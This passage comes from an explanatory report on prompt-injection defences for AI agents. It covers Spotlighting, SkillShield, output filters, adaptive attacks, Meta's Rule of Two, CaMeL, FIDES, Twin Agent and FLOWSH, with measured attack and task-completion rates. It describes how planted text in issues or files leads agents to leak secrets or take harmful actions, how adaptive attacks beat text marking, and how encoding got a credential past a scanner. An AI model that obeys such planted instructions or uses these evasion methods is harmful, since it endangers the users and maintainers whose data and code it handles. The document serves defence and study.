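Developers can instead mark untrusted text with a method called Spotlighting, which puts delimiters around the text and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model is less likely to lose track of the request. Both methods add little overhead, but they rely on the model to follow the right instructions.

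SkillShield, a system by Wu and colleagues that adds security guidance to the system prompt, has the same dependence. It derives the guidance from known attacks or from records of an agent's failures. The harness loads all the guidance at the start of a session, because a model that loaded it only when needed might read a malicious request first.

Wu and colleagues tested SkillShield with six models on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents. One skill covering every class of threat cut the share of harmful actions carried out from 67.4% to 43.6%. A skill written for a single class cut it to 14.5%, but developers rarely know in advance which threat they will face. All the skills had the same length limit, so the general one had less room for detail on each threat. On average, agents refused only 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds, although the researchers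 did not measure how many tasks the agents completed.

The benchmark put the harmful request in the task itself rather than in a file or web page that the agent found. The results are therefore more about whether the agent obeys a malicious user than about indirect prompt injection. Wu and colleagues also did not test attacks optimized against the skill.

Output filters check what leaves the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine configurations against an attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked throughout was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user received it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of filter suits a chatbot that holds known secrets and can send data only through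 its replies. It is less well suited to a coding agent, which can send data through many channels and encode it first. Guan used encoding to get a credential past GitHub's scanner.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of attacks, many of them written before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues argue that such tests measure very little, because a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. They revised their attacks using automated search, reinforcement learning and human competitors, and none of the 12 defences they tested proved robust.

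Text marking can be far less effective against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. Fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Both methods draw the model's attention to the user's task, which helps little when the planted text presents the attacker's request as part of that task.

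*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks had attack success rates of up to 50% against adaptive ones.

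*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested more advanced models in November. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant, withstanding 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% at the largest budget. The attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon. More capable attacking models had more success, so improvements in models help attackers as well as defenders.

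Despite these results, training and filters still have some use. A defence that forces an attacker to make hundreds of attempts will stop many careless attacks, and the repeated failures may expose the attacker. But a low attack success rate on a fixed test is a poor reason to give an agent broad permissions.

### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit its actions, and repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent that has read a stranger's issue could open the calendar library's public files but not the maintainer's private projects. It could still propose a fix, as any stranger can, but the fix would need the maintainer's approval.

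Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a checklist. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's test for data theft, but it also covers deletion and sabotage because the third property includes changing things.

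Meta's coding example is an internal agent that can access and change production systems. To satisfy the rule, Meta would filter everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. This is practical for a company whose own staff write most of its code, but much harder for a public project that depends on bug reports and packages from strangers. The rule's exception for human approval is also weak if people approve almost everything, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

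### An issue-sorting agent with broad and narrow permissions

Suppose the maintainer of the calendar library wants an agent to label each new issue. In a setup with broad access, the agent can run commands, use the network, and change both code and issues. Its commands can read the model's API key, and its workflow shares a cache with the workflow that publishes releases.

In a narrow version, a script sends the text of the issue to a model that has no tools. The model must answer with one of five labels. The script rejects any other answer and applies a valid label itself, using a token that the model cannot access.

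| Attacker's aim | With broad permissions | With narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | Read the keys and post them in a comment | No direct route, because the model can only choose a label |
| Alter the library | Change the code or the files in the shared cache | No direct route |
| Tamper with other issues | Edit or close them | No direct route, because the script labels only the new issue |
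| Deceive other users | Post false advice in the project's name | Give the issue a misleading label |
| Get a false verdict | Choose a wrong label or forge a note that the issue has passed its checks | Choose a wrong label |
| Waste money | Start long tasks with many tool calls | Submit many issues, each costing one model call |
| Mislead another agent | Plant instructions in the project's files | Leave them in the issue for the next agent that reads it |

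A wrong label can still cause harm. A serious security report labelled as a question might go unread for weeks, and a label that automatically started a more powerful agent would let the attacker reach that agent. The maintainer should therefore require a person's approval before any label starts a privileged job. The narrow version is also less useful, since it cannot ask the reporter for missing details or search for duplicates.

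### How information-flow designs protect the choice of action

Five labels are enough for sorting issues, but many jobs require an agent to pass longer text from an untrusted source to a tool. In 2023, Willison proposed a design in which one model plans and acts while another reads the untrusted text. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, adds labels that record where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. The calendar library can serve as an example. Its maintainer asks the agent to email a colleague a summary of the newest issue.

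1. A privileged model receives the maintainer's request but not the issue. It writes a plan as a short program that fetches the issue, obtains a summary and sends it to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the issue as a value that the privileged model never reads.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the issue and writes the summary. If the issue contains a request for a password, this model has no means of fetching one.
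4. The interpreter labels the summary with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, also ordinary code, which checks the tool, its inputs and their labels. It then allows or denies the call.

The privileged model chose the actions before any component had read the issue, so the stranger's text cannot add a new action, but it can still affect the data those actions use. If the maintainer had asked the agent to send private notes to an address given in the issue, the stranger would have chosen the recipient. The policy could block that email because the address would be labelled as coming from an untrusted source, but it would not stop the stranger from making the summary false.

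CaMeL checks its policies against one tool call at a time. CaMeLoT also checks the whole plan before execution, for example to ensure that approval always precedes a certain action. If the check fails, the privileged model receives an example of what could go wrong and revises the plan.

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, applies labels to an agent that chooses its steps as it goes. One label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture of the two is untrusted. Another lists the people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only people on both lists may read text derived from both files:

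{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The basic policies then allow the agent to take a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted, and to send data only to people on the data's list of readers. Applying them doesn't require judging whether a text looks malicious.

FIDES keeps untrusted results in variables that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading their contents. If the planning model reads one, its whole context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions from then on. When the planning model needs only a yes or no, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, a quarantined model can supply the answer. An attacker may influence that answer but cannot fit a new instruction into it.

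Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the yes-or-no feature. After they had corrected the benchmark's scoring errors, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against any agent with the policies on. With the policies off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, so hiding text in variables was not enough. The policies had a considerable cost even when nobody was attacking:

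| Tasks completed | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, reduced the loss. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at using the variables. Many other failures happened because the policy worked as intended. For example, it refused a payment that the user had asked the agent to make by following the instructions in a file.

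Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured similar losses for CaMeL in *Twin Agent*. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 41.5% to zero, but task completion also fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. The researchers had limited how many times CaMeL could revise a failed plan, which they say accounts for about four percentage points of that drop.

### Why open-ended coding is a hard case

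Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls will complete it whatever the data contains. Emailing a summary is data independent, but fixing a bug is not, because the agent runs a test, reads the error, opens a file that the error mentions and chooses its next step from what it finds. It cannot plan which file to change before it has read the bug report.

Hu and colleagues measured this difficulty on 232 real GitHub issues, into which they inserted instructions to create or delete a file. Their own design, Twin Agent, has one agent that reads the issue and another that can change the code. At each step, the reading agent may send the acting agent a hint of up to 100 characters, and a detector blocks suspicious hints. All three designs used GPT-5.2:

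| Design | Bugs fixed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Separate agents with no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

The zero for complete separation is unsurprising, since the acting agent never learned what the bug was. Twin Agent was as useful as the ordinary agent but cost about twice as much to run.

In an adaptive test, the attacker's text made the reading agent copy a hint that the researchers had optimized in advance. The acting agent took the harmful action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). None of those 11 attacks worked again when rerun five times each, which suggests that chance played a part. Twin Agent relies on the difficulty of fitting an effective injection into a short hint, and Hu and colleagues say it offers no formal guarantee. Its acting agent also reads the repository and command output directly, so it would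 have no special protection against a poisoned test file or the error messages that Fu and colleagues found so effective.

A policy can check an email's recipient before the email goes out, but the text of a shell command may not reveal which files it will read or which servers it will contact. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a sandbox, records every file the command opens and combines those files' labels. It holds changes to files in a temporary layer until the policy has checked them. It checks network requests before they leave, since nobody can take back data that a server has received. Files keep their labels afterwards, so untrusted text does not become trusted by passing through a file.

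The researchers compared FLOWSH with a sandbox that allowed everything, using GPT-6.2 Sol. The coding tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and the office tasks were the researchers' own:

| Measure | Permissive sandbox | FLOWSH |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with someone to approve requests | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approval requests per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
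| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with nobody to approve | 77.9% | 61.8% |
| Office tasks completed, with nobody to approve | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Attack success rate in office tasks, with nobody to approve | 100% | 0% |

In the attack test, the researchers gave the attacker complete control of the model's output as soon as the planted text reached the model. FLOWSH still blocked all 40 attacks, so its protection did not depend on the model ignoring the planted text. Agents with FLOWSH took 17% to 34% longer to finish their tasks.

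Fewer approval requests may be as valuable as the blocking, because people review a few requests more carefully than hundreds. But the approver in these tests was a program that always made the right choice. The losses were greatest when a task combined untrusted text with private data, as a developer's work often does. FLOWSH completed only six of 27 such runs with nobody to approve requests.

Its protection depends on correct labels as well. The researchers labelled package registries as trusted, although attackers have distributed malware through npm. They also let an agent that had read untrusted text change files in its working folder, so an injection could still add a vulnerability to the project itself.

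In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether such designs would withstand a strong adaptive attacker. They proposed tests in which the attacker knows the policy and tries to forge labels and deceive the person who approves exceptions. The FLOWSH experiment covers an attacker who controls the model, but not one who uses these methods.

### Whether better models make the risk manageable

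David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a lasting risk. He recommends reducing its likelihood, limiting the damage, and distrusting any product whose seller claims it can stop prompt injection. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, that system may be a poor use of a language model. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which caused about a decade of data breaches before safer defaults became common.

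The opposing argument is that models have become good enough to change this calculation. The Decoder took the zero in Anthropic's browser tests as a sign that Claude Opus 5 might have solved the problem there. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, although using one will not always be feasible or affordable. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer limits the refunds they can give because some customers will deceive them. By that standard, an agent only needs to be harder to fool than a person and to work within limits that keep the harm from each mistake acceptable.

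The comparison is reasonable for small, reversible actions, but an attacker can practise privately on the same model that a project uses and then try the result on many projects. A fraudster has no exact copy of the worker to practise on. Opus 5 also did far worse in coding tests against a stronger attacker.

The two sides differ less in their practical advice. David C accepts that training and text marking make attacks harder, and OpenAI recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do. For example, ChatGPT checks whether a link would send information from the conversation to a third party and, if so, asks the user or blocks it. The two sides differ on how much autonomy better models could eventually justify. At present, the maintainer of the calendar library could reasonably let an agent label strangers' issues unattended, but should not let the same agent publish releases.
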